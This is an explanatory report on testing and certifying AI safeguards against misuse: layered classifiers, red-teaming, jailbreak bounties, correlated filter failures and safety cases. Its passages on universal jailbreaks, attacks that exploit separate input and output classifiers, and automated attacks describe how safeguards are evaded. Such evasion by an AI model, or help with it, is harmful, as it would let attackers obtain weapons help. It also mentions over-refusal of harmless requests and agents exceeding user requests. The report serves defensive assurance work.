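# How AI safeguards are tested and certified against determined attackers

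## What the safeguards are and what it means to assure them

AI safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop people from getting harmful help from a model. This report covers help that could lead to severe harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons or with attacks on the computer systems that run banks and power grids. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as software that blocks dangerous answers and staff who close abusers' accounts. Developers usually combine several so that one can catch what another misses, and they call this layered safeguards or defence in depth. Assuring safeguards means giving other people good reason to believe that they work well enough.

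For a while developers could mostly avoid that task. They argued that their models couldn't do serious damage even without safeguards, as Goemans, Buhl and colleagues noted in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). That argument no longer works for the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September 2026, states that Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing such a model to the public has to rest heavily on its safeguards.

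### One request, layer by layer

A user who asks for help with a failing experiment on a respiratory virus could be a vaccine researcher or someone who wants a weapon. OpenAI describes Astra's safeguard layers in enough detail to follow such a request through them, though other companies arrange theirs differently.

The model's response depends first on whose account the message comes from. Vetted life-science organisations can join a trusted-access programme and get answers that the general public does not. Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk get a version of the model that refuses more. In a parallel programme for cybersecurity, Astra builds a trial attack on a software flaw in 92% of tasks with trusted access, compared with 2.4% without it.

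The next safeguard is a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that reads a conversation, or signals inside the model, and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. OpenAI's first tier is a fast, crude filter that only flags conversations touching on the sensitive fields. The virus question does, so the system passes it to a slower second model, which compares the answer with a written list of threats and blocks the answer if it ranks as high risk.

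Astra itself may also refuse a request, because OpenAI has trained it to. A way of prompting that gets the refused answer anyway is called a jailbreak. If it also works on most other weapons questions, it is a universal jailbreak, which is much more useful to an attacker. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers track the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. When the pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text, runs a separate check, and either resumes or blocks it. Another monitor reads the model's written reasoning and its actions to guard against a different problem, an AI agent that goes beyond what its user asked for.

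If the answer still gets out, OpenAI sends accounts whose activity crosses set thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. It can then tighten the blocking, cut off some capabilities, or ban the user. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that stored logs help developers spot patterns that real-time systems miss, with some loss of privacy for users.

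OpenAI does not expect every layer to hold every time. It works from a threat model, a statement of who the attackers are, what they want, and what skill, time and money they have. One of its threat models concerns a novice trying to produce a known pathogen. The company hypothesizes that such a person would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, a single leaked answer matters less than a steady supply, which bans interrupt. The reasoning is sensible, but it depends on the hypothesis. If an attacker lacked only one answer, the later layers would act too late.

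Safeguards sometimes block harmless requests, and these errors are called false positives. For example, questions about lab results and symptoms could trigger a switch from Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, to a less capable one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut such biology-related switches by about 85%. Blocking a larger share of dangerous requests usually means blocking more harmless ones too. When the testing organisation SecureBio compared Astra's safeguards with those of OpenAI's previous model, it found that Astra's refused more dangerous biology requests (82.9%, up from 66.2%) but allowed fewer harmless ones (95.3%, down from 99%).

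### Finding flaws, measuring strength, justifying release

People use the word "testing" for three different jobs, and they often quote a result from one as though it settled another.

Red-teaming and bug bounties are mainly ways to find flaws. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to defeat the safeguards. Bug bounties pay outsiders for each jailbreak they report. OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time for one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra, and its searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with developing attacks. The company then took measures against them. Such searches show developers what to repair but not how many flaws remain.

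To compare the strength of safeguards, testers usually use the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that get the harmful output, as judged by a stated rule. If 3 attempts in 100 produce an answer that the judges count as usable, the rate is 3%. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* that the rate varies from one session to the next even on the same system. It also depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose.

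OpenAI reports that Astra refused 97.3% of the time on a set of attacks aimed at high-risk biology, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 5.8% of the time. The low score exaggerates the older model's weakness in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the set from prompts designed to break its earlier models. These attacks were static, meaning they were fixed in advance. An adaptive attack changes in response to what the target does, as when a tester reads a refusal and tries a different approach. OpenAI scores the model more strictly against adaptive attackers. If the attacker has a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

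Under that scoring rule, a success rate means little unless one knows how many tries the attacker gets. Astra failed to refuse 2.7% of static attacks. If each new attempt had an independent 2.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰, or about 94%. This is not an estimate of Astra's security, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI tested the bare model without its outer layers.

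The third job is to justify a decision by arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, given who is likely to attack and what they would gain. Part of that gain is uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. Anthropic, for example, tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models would miss, and worries much less about flaws that those models can also find. OpenAI made its justification in an internal Safeguards Report. An advisory group based its recommendation on the report, and the company's leaders used it to conclude that the protections were sufficient for launch. Neither a list of repaired jailbreaks nor a refusal rate would have been enough on its own to support that conclusion.

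### Why an attacker is different from an accident

Engineers have long practice in showing that a machine is safe from faults. For example, a company that runs enough pumps for long enough can estimate how often they fail, and nobody is searching for the one combination of settings that will wreck them.

Multiplying the miss rates of two filters can understate the risk from an attacker who searches for weaknesses. If each filter misses one dangerous request in a hundred, and the misses are random and independent, both will miss the same request only once in ten thousand. But an attacker looks for exactly the requests that both filters miss, and filters that learned from similar examples may well share a blind spot. OpenAI says it trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to keep their failures from coinciding. That should help, but only a test of the layers together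 can show how much.

Attackers also learn a little from each refusal about where the boundary lies. They share jailbreaks too, so one person may spend months finding one that thousands can then use with no effort. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) points out that a test can mislead simply because the evaluators put less work into finding jailbreaks than all the users together will. Even without malice, heavy use can turn up inputs that tests miss. An input that occurs once in ten million messages will probably never appear in a test of ten thousand, but a service that handles a billion messages will receive it about a hundred times.

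Because developers cannot match outside attackers in number, many give their testers advantages that attackers lack. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' policies, and its external testers learned which layer had blocked them. If well-informed testers struggle, attackers who are no more skilled or persistent should struggle more.

### What a safety case is

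A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. Some industries call it an assurance case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into a scope, an objective, arguments and evidence, and stresses that it concerns outcomes. Showing that a developer followed best practice is not enough, because the developer could still release something dangerous. The developer also bears the burden of proof, so a system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

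In an invented example, a company wants to open a chemistry assistant to the public for one year. Its top claim is that doing so will not materially raise the chance of someone making a chemical weapon.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The safeguards block nearly all requests for weapons help, even from skilled people | Twelve paid specialists attacked the service for six weeks and got usable answers to 3 of 200 test questions |
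| Anyone who gets past the safeguards loses access before collecting enough answers to matter | In a drill, the company closed 28 of 30 attackers' accounts within two days; chemists estimate that the project would take months |
| Nobody can reach the model except through the safeguards | An outside security audit found no unprotected route |

Goemans and colleagues describe the two kinds of step in such an argument. Decomposition splits the top claim into parts and requires a side-claim that the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces something the company cannot observe with something it can. For example, the specialists stand in for real attackers, and a closed account stands in for a person who has lost access.

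The second substitution fails here because a banned user can open a new account. Every figure in the middle row is still true, but the figures no longer support the sub-claim above them, so the top claim is no longer supported either. Goemans and colleagues call such a doubt a defeater, and they want authors to write defeaters openly into the case. The company could add identity checks and test them, or try to show that even an unlimited supply of accounts would yield too few answers.

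Safety cases come from industries that learned from disasters. A 1957 fire at Windscale, a British plutonium plant, led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases in the British nuclear industry to 1965. Offshore oil followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The first of the official inquiry's 106 recommendations was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation, according to Thompson and Taylor (2018) in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*. Safety in these industries had traditionally meant obeying design rules, and the accidents suggested that a firm could do so without examining its system as a whole.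 Aviation and defence also use safety cases.

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues made an early detailed proposal for using safety cases with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Others had already asked developers for evidence of safety but hadn't specified what that evidence should be. Later that year, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began work on sketches of safety cases, and noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included versions of the idea in their plans for more capable models.

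Some specialists in the older tradition have criticized AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision already made. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering choices from the first design onward, while AI safety cases have too often started from a finished model that passed its tests. They also point out that safety and security cases have historically been separate fields, though safeguards against misuse belong to both. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the older tradition, although most practitioners think they do.

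### Weak attackers and an undefined harm

A null result is a test that finds no failure. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra's safeguards and reported no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The safeguards may be strong, or the attackers may have been too weak, too few or too short of time. AISI accepts a red team's failure as evidence only alongside positive reasons to think the team was capable and had good incentives to succeed. Astra shows why this caution is needed, since OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks and the outside result alone would have given a more favourable picture. The two results need not conflict, because the outside teams' criteria were demanding and they may have tested a version that already included the fixes.

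The other difficulty is deciding what a test should count as a failure. Anthropic treats developing an attack on a software flaw as high-risk, but also as part of the daily work of security professionals. The difference depends on who is asking and what they are authorised to do, and the text of a request may not reveal either. OpenAI adds that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions or accounts, into something harmful. A tester who grades answers one at a time would pass every step. Because there is no complete definition of "harmful", each test relies on an approximate one, and an attacker can look for harmful uses that it doesn't cover.

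## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: testing one layer, then the layers together

Anthropic published one such approximate definition of harm in early 2025, together with the safety classifiers it had trained to enforce that definition. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) calls the definition a constitution. It lists, in ordinary language, what the classifiers should block and what they should let through. Anthropic hoped the classifiers would allow it to release more capable models under its own safety policy. It has since replaced the system, and the models the system protected are long out of date. But paid testers, automated programs and the public all attacked the system, and Anthropic published figures each time, so readers can compare the results.

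### From a written list to a filter

Sharma and colleagues worry mainly about universal jailbreaks. Like OpenAI, they assume a novice trying to make a weapon needs help at nearly every step, and they add that the novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

The published list concerns chemical weapons. Its harmful half covers obtaining, making, formulating and delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled substances, as well as evading the controls on buying these chemicals. The harmless half names dozens of permitted topics, from cleaning products to school laboratory work. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is not meant to block them.

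To turn the list into a filter, Anthropic used a version of Claude that was trained to be helpful but never trained to refuse. This "helpful-only" model wrote questions on the listed topics and then answered them. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. For their first prototype, they also added model-generated attacks. They then trained two language models on the labelled examples.

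One of these, the input classifier, reads what the user sends. The output classifier reads only Claude's answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set threshold. In a check on 10,000 attacks, 117 answers already contained harmful content when the system stopped them.

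The list specifies what Anthropic meant to block, and anyone can read it. If a new threat appears, staff can add a line and generate new examples. But the classifiers learned from examples and don't look requests up in the list, so nobody can work out from the list alone how they will treat an unfamiliar request.

Some lines of the list are also more precise than others. Schedule 1 names specific chemicals, but the line that treats "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons as harmless doesn't define when vague information becomes specific. In practice, the model that writes the training examples sets that boundary, and staff then shift it when they choose the blocking threshold.

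Adding the harmless half improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers could better separate school chemistry from weapons chemistry. With fewer harmless requests near the boundary, Anthropic could set a stricter threshold without increasing false positives.

### The first bug bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 were active over two months. They received ten questions that the model was supposed to refuse, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got all ten answered. An automated grader passed an answer if it had at least half as much relevant detail as the helpful-only model's answers. For most of the programme, testers learned which answers had passed and could then try once more.

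No tester got all ten answers. The testers submitted 113 reports after roughly 4,720 hours of work by one rough estimate, though Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000". Nine reports contained more than six answers that passed the grader. Under a stricter standard, which required the full detail an unguarded model would give, no report contained more than five passing answers, and the most successful tester had six across all their reports.

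The prototype achieved this partly by refusing so much that it would have blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The result showed that strong protection was possible but left open whether it could be practical. The grading was also flawed. Many of the highest-scoring answers earned their points by being long, and Sharma and colleagues think they would have helped an attacker much less than their scores suggest. This makes the result somewhat stronger, because the grader found no complete success even though it scored answers generously.

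Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the goal of finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, because he thought one that worked on only some of them would still have shown a worrying gap. The bounty's figures give his objection some support. The hardest question was jailbroken in only four reports and the easiest in more than thirty, so meeting a pass mark of ten out of ten depends heavily on the hardest question in the set. The right pass mark depends on the threat model. Ten out of ten seems reasonable for a novice who needs help at every step, but a trained chemist who is stuck on one problem needs only one answer.

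### Automated attacks and the price of blocking

Sharma and colleagues built a lighter version for everyday use. They trained the classifiers from a smaller model, greatly expanded the list of harmless topics and limited the system to chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time when the classifiers protected it. The researchers made about 10,000 prompts, plus a separate set of 5,681 based on techniques not used in training the classifiers.

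The 86% attack success rate depends on how people assembled and graded the attacks, as well as on Claude itself. When the researchers replayed a sample of queries from the bug bounty against a safety-trained Claude without classifiers, only 14% succeeded, about a sixth of the automated test's rate for much the same safeguard. Bounty testers had often altered the questions so much that even the helpful-only model gave a passing answer 16% of the time. For the automated test, the researchers had thrown out prompts that failed against the helpful-only model, and they also used a different pass mark.

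The lighter version refused far less often. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to distinguish from chance. People asking about chemistry would have seen more refusals, because the classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions and 1.5% of an easier set. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

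### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers online. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and they received automated feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough. On the third day, the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

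Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline universal. The other two entrants had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. In all, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, and Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

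Anthropic points out that real attackers would have had a harder time. Participants learned from the grader when an answer was good, but someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could have patched them or investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. The grader made some errors, refusing to grade about 1% of submissions, but by Anthropic's count only 0.26% of results would have changed without these errors.

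These are fair points, and a real attacker also has more than a week. Anthropic announced on 3 February that thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak, and just ten days later, on 13 February, that the public had found one. Anyone who had taken the first result as evidence that amateurs couldn't find one had to change their mind. The two tests used different questions, rules and participants, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

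### The January 2026 redesign

Later testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The input classifier examined only the question and the output classifier examined only the answer, so neither assessed how the two fitted together. An answer such as "The second one, twice a day" may be good or terrible medical advice, depending on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had found ways to exploit this gap.

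Two of these jailbreaks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%. A weapon-maker using them would have got less reliable help, though Cunningham and colleagues expected that attackers could find versions that degraded the model's answers less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the question first and then keeps checking the answer in the context of that question as Claude writes. The existing input classifier could do this without special training, but it was larger than the old output classifier, so the new arrangement took 50% more compute to run.

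Red-teamers attacked both designs with a new set of eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 such jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, but the counts are small. If the new design had been no better than the old one, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, and two or fewer about one time in five (treating discoveries as independent random events). Testers also took longer to find jailbreaks that got all eight questions answered. They found four against the old design, after an average of 27 hours' work each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

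To reduce compute, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, much as OpenAI does for Astra. The smaller classifier checks everything and passes suspicious cases to the larger one. It never refuses a request itself, so many false alarms are acceptable. In the first version, it was about a third of the size of the second-stage classifier and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The two stages together therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything.

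The final version uses a first stage that needs even less compute, a linear probe. It reads activations, the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes, so it adds very little work. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, based on an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score is high, the system runs the second-stage classifier and combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight.

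| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Traffic refused | Classifier cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, much less than the original system did. It also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. That comparison slightly overstates the redesign's improvement, because Anthropic's later implementation of the old design had already reached 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the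 system ran on real traffic and recorded what it would have blocked.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours testing the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. One discovery is too few to confidently rank this system above the previous two. It is safer to conclude that Anthropic made the classifiers use far less compute without a visible loss of protection.

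### When two layers miss the same requests

Cunningham and colleagues found that pairing the probe with a separate classifier worked better than pairing two separate classifiers, even though the probe took by far the least compute of the three. This is because a second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses.

Suppose each of two layers misses 5% of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of dangerous requests. Now suppose one dangerous request in ten is hard to recognise, and each layer catches all the easy requests but misses half of the hard ones. Each layer still misses 5% overall. But even if the layers' misses are independent among the hard requests, both layers miss a quarter of those, which is 2.5% of all dangerous requests and ten times the earlier figure of 0.25%.

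Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If two layers check the same requests and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of them, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same requests. For two layers that each miss 5%, the formula reduces to 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%.

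| Correlation (ρ) | Both layers miss | Misses per 10,000 dangerous requests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 73 |
| 0.3 | 1.68% | 168 |
| 0.5 | 2.63% | 263 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples the number of dangerous requests that get through. All of these figures depend on the requests arriving in a fixed mix. In the example above, an attacker who works out which requests are hard and sends only those will get past both layers a quarter of the time.

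In practice, the correlation between filters' errors can be large. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied filters that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the filters should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing an AI judge with a simple set of text-matching rules worked far better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, yet the pair missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent.

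So a mediocre filter that works differently can add more than a second good filter of the same kind. Yang also tried improving the rules, and the new version missed fewer actions when tested alone, which a team testing each layer separately would have recorded as progress. But the combined system gained nothing, because a stack of three AI judges already caught every additional action that the new rules caught.

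Programs developed separately can still make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote software to the same specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts, and warns that AI systems drawn from one model are even more alike. The probe is a partial exception. It was trained on much the same data as Anthropic's separate classifiers, but its scores correlated less with the classifiers' scores than those did with each other, presumably because the probe uses Claude's activations instead of the text.

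Adding a stage doesn't always multiply protection. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the second classifier sees only the exchanges the first one flags, so a dangerous exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently missed 5% of dangerous exchanges, together they would miss 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The design is meant to save money, and the researchers limited the extra misses by setting the first stage to flag very freely.

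### Testing the assembled system

Even with an accurate correlation, a developer couldn't predict how the complete system will hold up, because the formula describes two layers checking the same fixed requests, while attackers write new requests for whatever system they face. The full system may be stronger than separate tests suggest, if one filter catches the prompts that get past another, but it may also be weaker.

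Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards one at a time and then in combination, mainly on a small open model from 2023. Wherever they had enough data to compare, more attacks got through the combination than they would have expected from the separate results. The combination also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with an expected 60%. Nearly all the protection came from one safeguard, a classifier that cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. A different kind of attacker, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got 19% of attacks past the same classifier.

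The exact percentages probably don't apply to today's models, which have much stronger safeguards. The ordering problem seems general, since a filter's measured strength depended heavily on who was attacking it. In *STACK* (2025), the research organisation FAR.AI reported that a set of safeguards that had stopped every ordinary attack let through 71% of clearly harmful requests once testers attacked its components in turn.

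Some failures lie outside the individual components. During Anthropic's first bug bounty, one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a programming error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Anyone testing the classifier alone would have concluded that it worked. Cunningham and colleagues found similar bugs during their own development work and recommend testing the whole path from the user's message to the text on the screen.

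A larger gap came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. More accurate classifiers would not have helped, because they were not running. A developer that claims its classifiers protect a model also has to show that they run everywhere people can reach it, including through routes closed to the public.

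### What hours of red-teaming measure

Anthropic's best-known figures for these systems are total hours spent attacking them: over 3,000 in the bug bounty, about 3,700 in the public challenge, and over 1,700 for the redesign. A large total can be made up of short efforts. The bounty's estimated 4,720 hours average about 26 per active participant, and the challenge's hours average about 11. The one jailbreak that got every question answered against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Some participants surely worked much longer than average, but a thousand people trying for three hours each may all give up at the same early obstacle, and their total would equal that of thirty people who each spent 100 hours.

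Skill and tools matter at least as much. In the bounty for the two-stage system, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result alone therefore understated what a capable attacker could do.

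In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* presented a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Classifier-based safeguards had already survived thousands of hours of red-teaming.

An hour count therefore supports only the claim that people with a certain level of skill, using the methods they knew and working for the prizes on offer, rarely or never succeeded in that time. This is still useful to know, because many would-be attackers are no better equipped. It gives little assurance against a new method, which can make years of earlier searching irrelevant. For the figure to be useful in a safety case, the developer has to report the testers' experience, their tools and the length of the longest individual efforts, and repeat the test when attack methods improve. Estimating risk from the figure also requires assumptions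 about who will attack and how often.

The automated attack also sets off a relatively large number of flags while it searches, so a company that watches for patterns across many exchanges has a chance to notice it and close the account. Anthropic's public challenge tested the classifiers without that response, and testing one layer alone in this way can make a system look weaker than it is.

Anthropic has since added another way to find misuse after it happens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each reply, to rate how harmful the conversation looks and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026,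 it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is better evidence of its value as an extra layer than the two percentages, which measure agreement with another classifier and so don't reflect misuse that both systems missed.

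## The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case

In 2025, AISI helped write a safety case for an imaginary developer, a complete argument from red-teaming results to an estimate of risk. The argument makes each assumption explicit so that readers can dispute it, but it proves nothing about any real model.

### Five steps and a template

The AI Security Institute's earlier *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, is closer to a checklist than the example safety case is. It sets out five steps, each of which produces a written record for the developer.

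| Step | What the developer produces |
|---|---|
| State the requirements | A statement of what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it covers and what it assumes |
| Plan the safeguards | A list of the safeguards that limit what users can get from the model, those that keep attackers out, and those that keep the others working over time |
| Document the evidence | Results from red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks, with outsiders either gathering the evidence or assessing it |
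| Plan regular reassessment | A plan for testing again as new jailbreaks appear and testing methods improve |
| Decide whether this is enough | A justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them, open to outside review and perhaps published in redacted form |

In the first step, the institute wants the developer to turn the rules for users in its usage policy into requirements on the safeguards. For example, a policy might say that users may not carry out cyberattacks. The corresponding requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, and a test can show that the safeguards fail to meet it. The accompanying template turns the steps into a list of questions, so that documents from different developers would cover the same topics. Neither the steps nor the template covers theft of the model itself.

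The last step is the hardest, because a developer could do everything on the list and still not know whether, say, 30 hours of work per jailbreak is enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025), the AI Security Institute asked which measurements of safeguards a developer should use, and what thresholds it should set for a given level of risk. The institute proposed an answer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with researchers from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two other institutions. The paper describes one way to use jailbreak tests to decide whether to release a model.

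### What the developer claims

The developer's top claim is that its assistant, with safeguards, does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a set threshold. Risk means expected harm, which the developer could count in deaths or dollars per year. Companies often describe risk levels in words such as "high", so the developer has to convert these into a number before it can argue for the claim. The developer accepts that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards.

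The attacker is a novice working alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice counts as making an attempt only after spending more than two weeks on it. The developer must also argue that the assistant could push the risk over the threshold only through novices following one particular route to harm. It bases this argument on expert judgement of the assistant's capability tests. This narrow threat model leaves out governments, trained teams, and chemists stuck on a single problem.

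The imaginary assistant has refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks and account bans. Staff report the worst cases to the police. The company pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

### Who attacks, and on what terms

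The red team tries to get the system to answer harmful requests that specialists have written to cover each stage of the route to harm. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the system to the test. If the real requests would reveal too much to the testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but it must then show that it trains the safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the real requests.

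The developer hires some of the attackers as contractors, based on their record of breaking safeguards. They earn a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk their results imply. Other attackers join through a public bug bounty and earn money only for requests they get the assistant to answer. Contractors should not own shares in the company, because shareholders gain if the assistant goes on sale. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than their peers, to keep the rest from getting bored.

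The rules mostly favour the attackers. They can enter anything, take the requests in any order, and use whatever a novice could, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. Each submission receives a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unguarded assistant's, and they can then try again. A real novice gets no score and may lose weeks to a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues consider a more realistic version that penalises wrong submissions heavily, but it works only if the testers don't already know the answers, and they would eventually learn them in a test that runs for months.

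### Combining the tests into one measure of effort

Testing every safeguard at once is awkward because banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. So the developer keeps their accounts open during the main evaluation. When a red-teamer does something that would have led to a ban, the developer tells them and adds time to their recorded total.

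A separate ban evaluation determines how much time to add. In it, another red team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Because these testers can't break the law, experts have to estimate how much faster a criminal would be. This kind of evidence is still uncommon. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and don't cover access controls or monitoring after release.

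The test also has to adjust for daily retraining, because red-teamers work faster than novices. A novice who finds a universal jailbreak can use only a few answers a day, and the jailbreak may no longer work after the next retraining. A red-teamer with the same jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests in an afternoon. In the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. The figure of three relies on experts' judgment that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day.

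Each tester's results form a curve that relates the number of requests answered to the time spent evading safeguards. Suppose a tester gets 20 requests answered in 12 days and would have lost four accounts. If getting a new account took two days in the ban evaluation, the total is 12 + 4 × 2 = 20 days, or one day per request. The developer combines all the testers' curves into a single distribution and extends it beyond the data.

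Adding up separate results in this way can go wrong if the parts interact, as Anthropic's correlated classifiers did. The main evaluation accounts for one such interaction, because a jailbreak that raises no flags also adds no time for bans. A fixed time penalty per ban would miss another, since an attacker may get faster at opening accounts with practice.

### From effort to expected harm

The extra effort reduces harm because attackers give up. In the uplift model, which converts effort into risk, an attacker has to make enough progress to cause harm before running out of patience.

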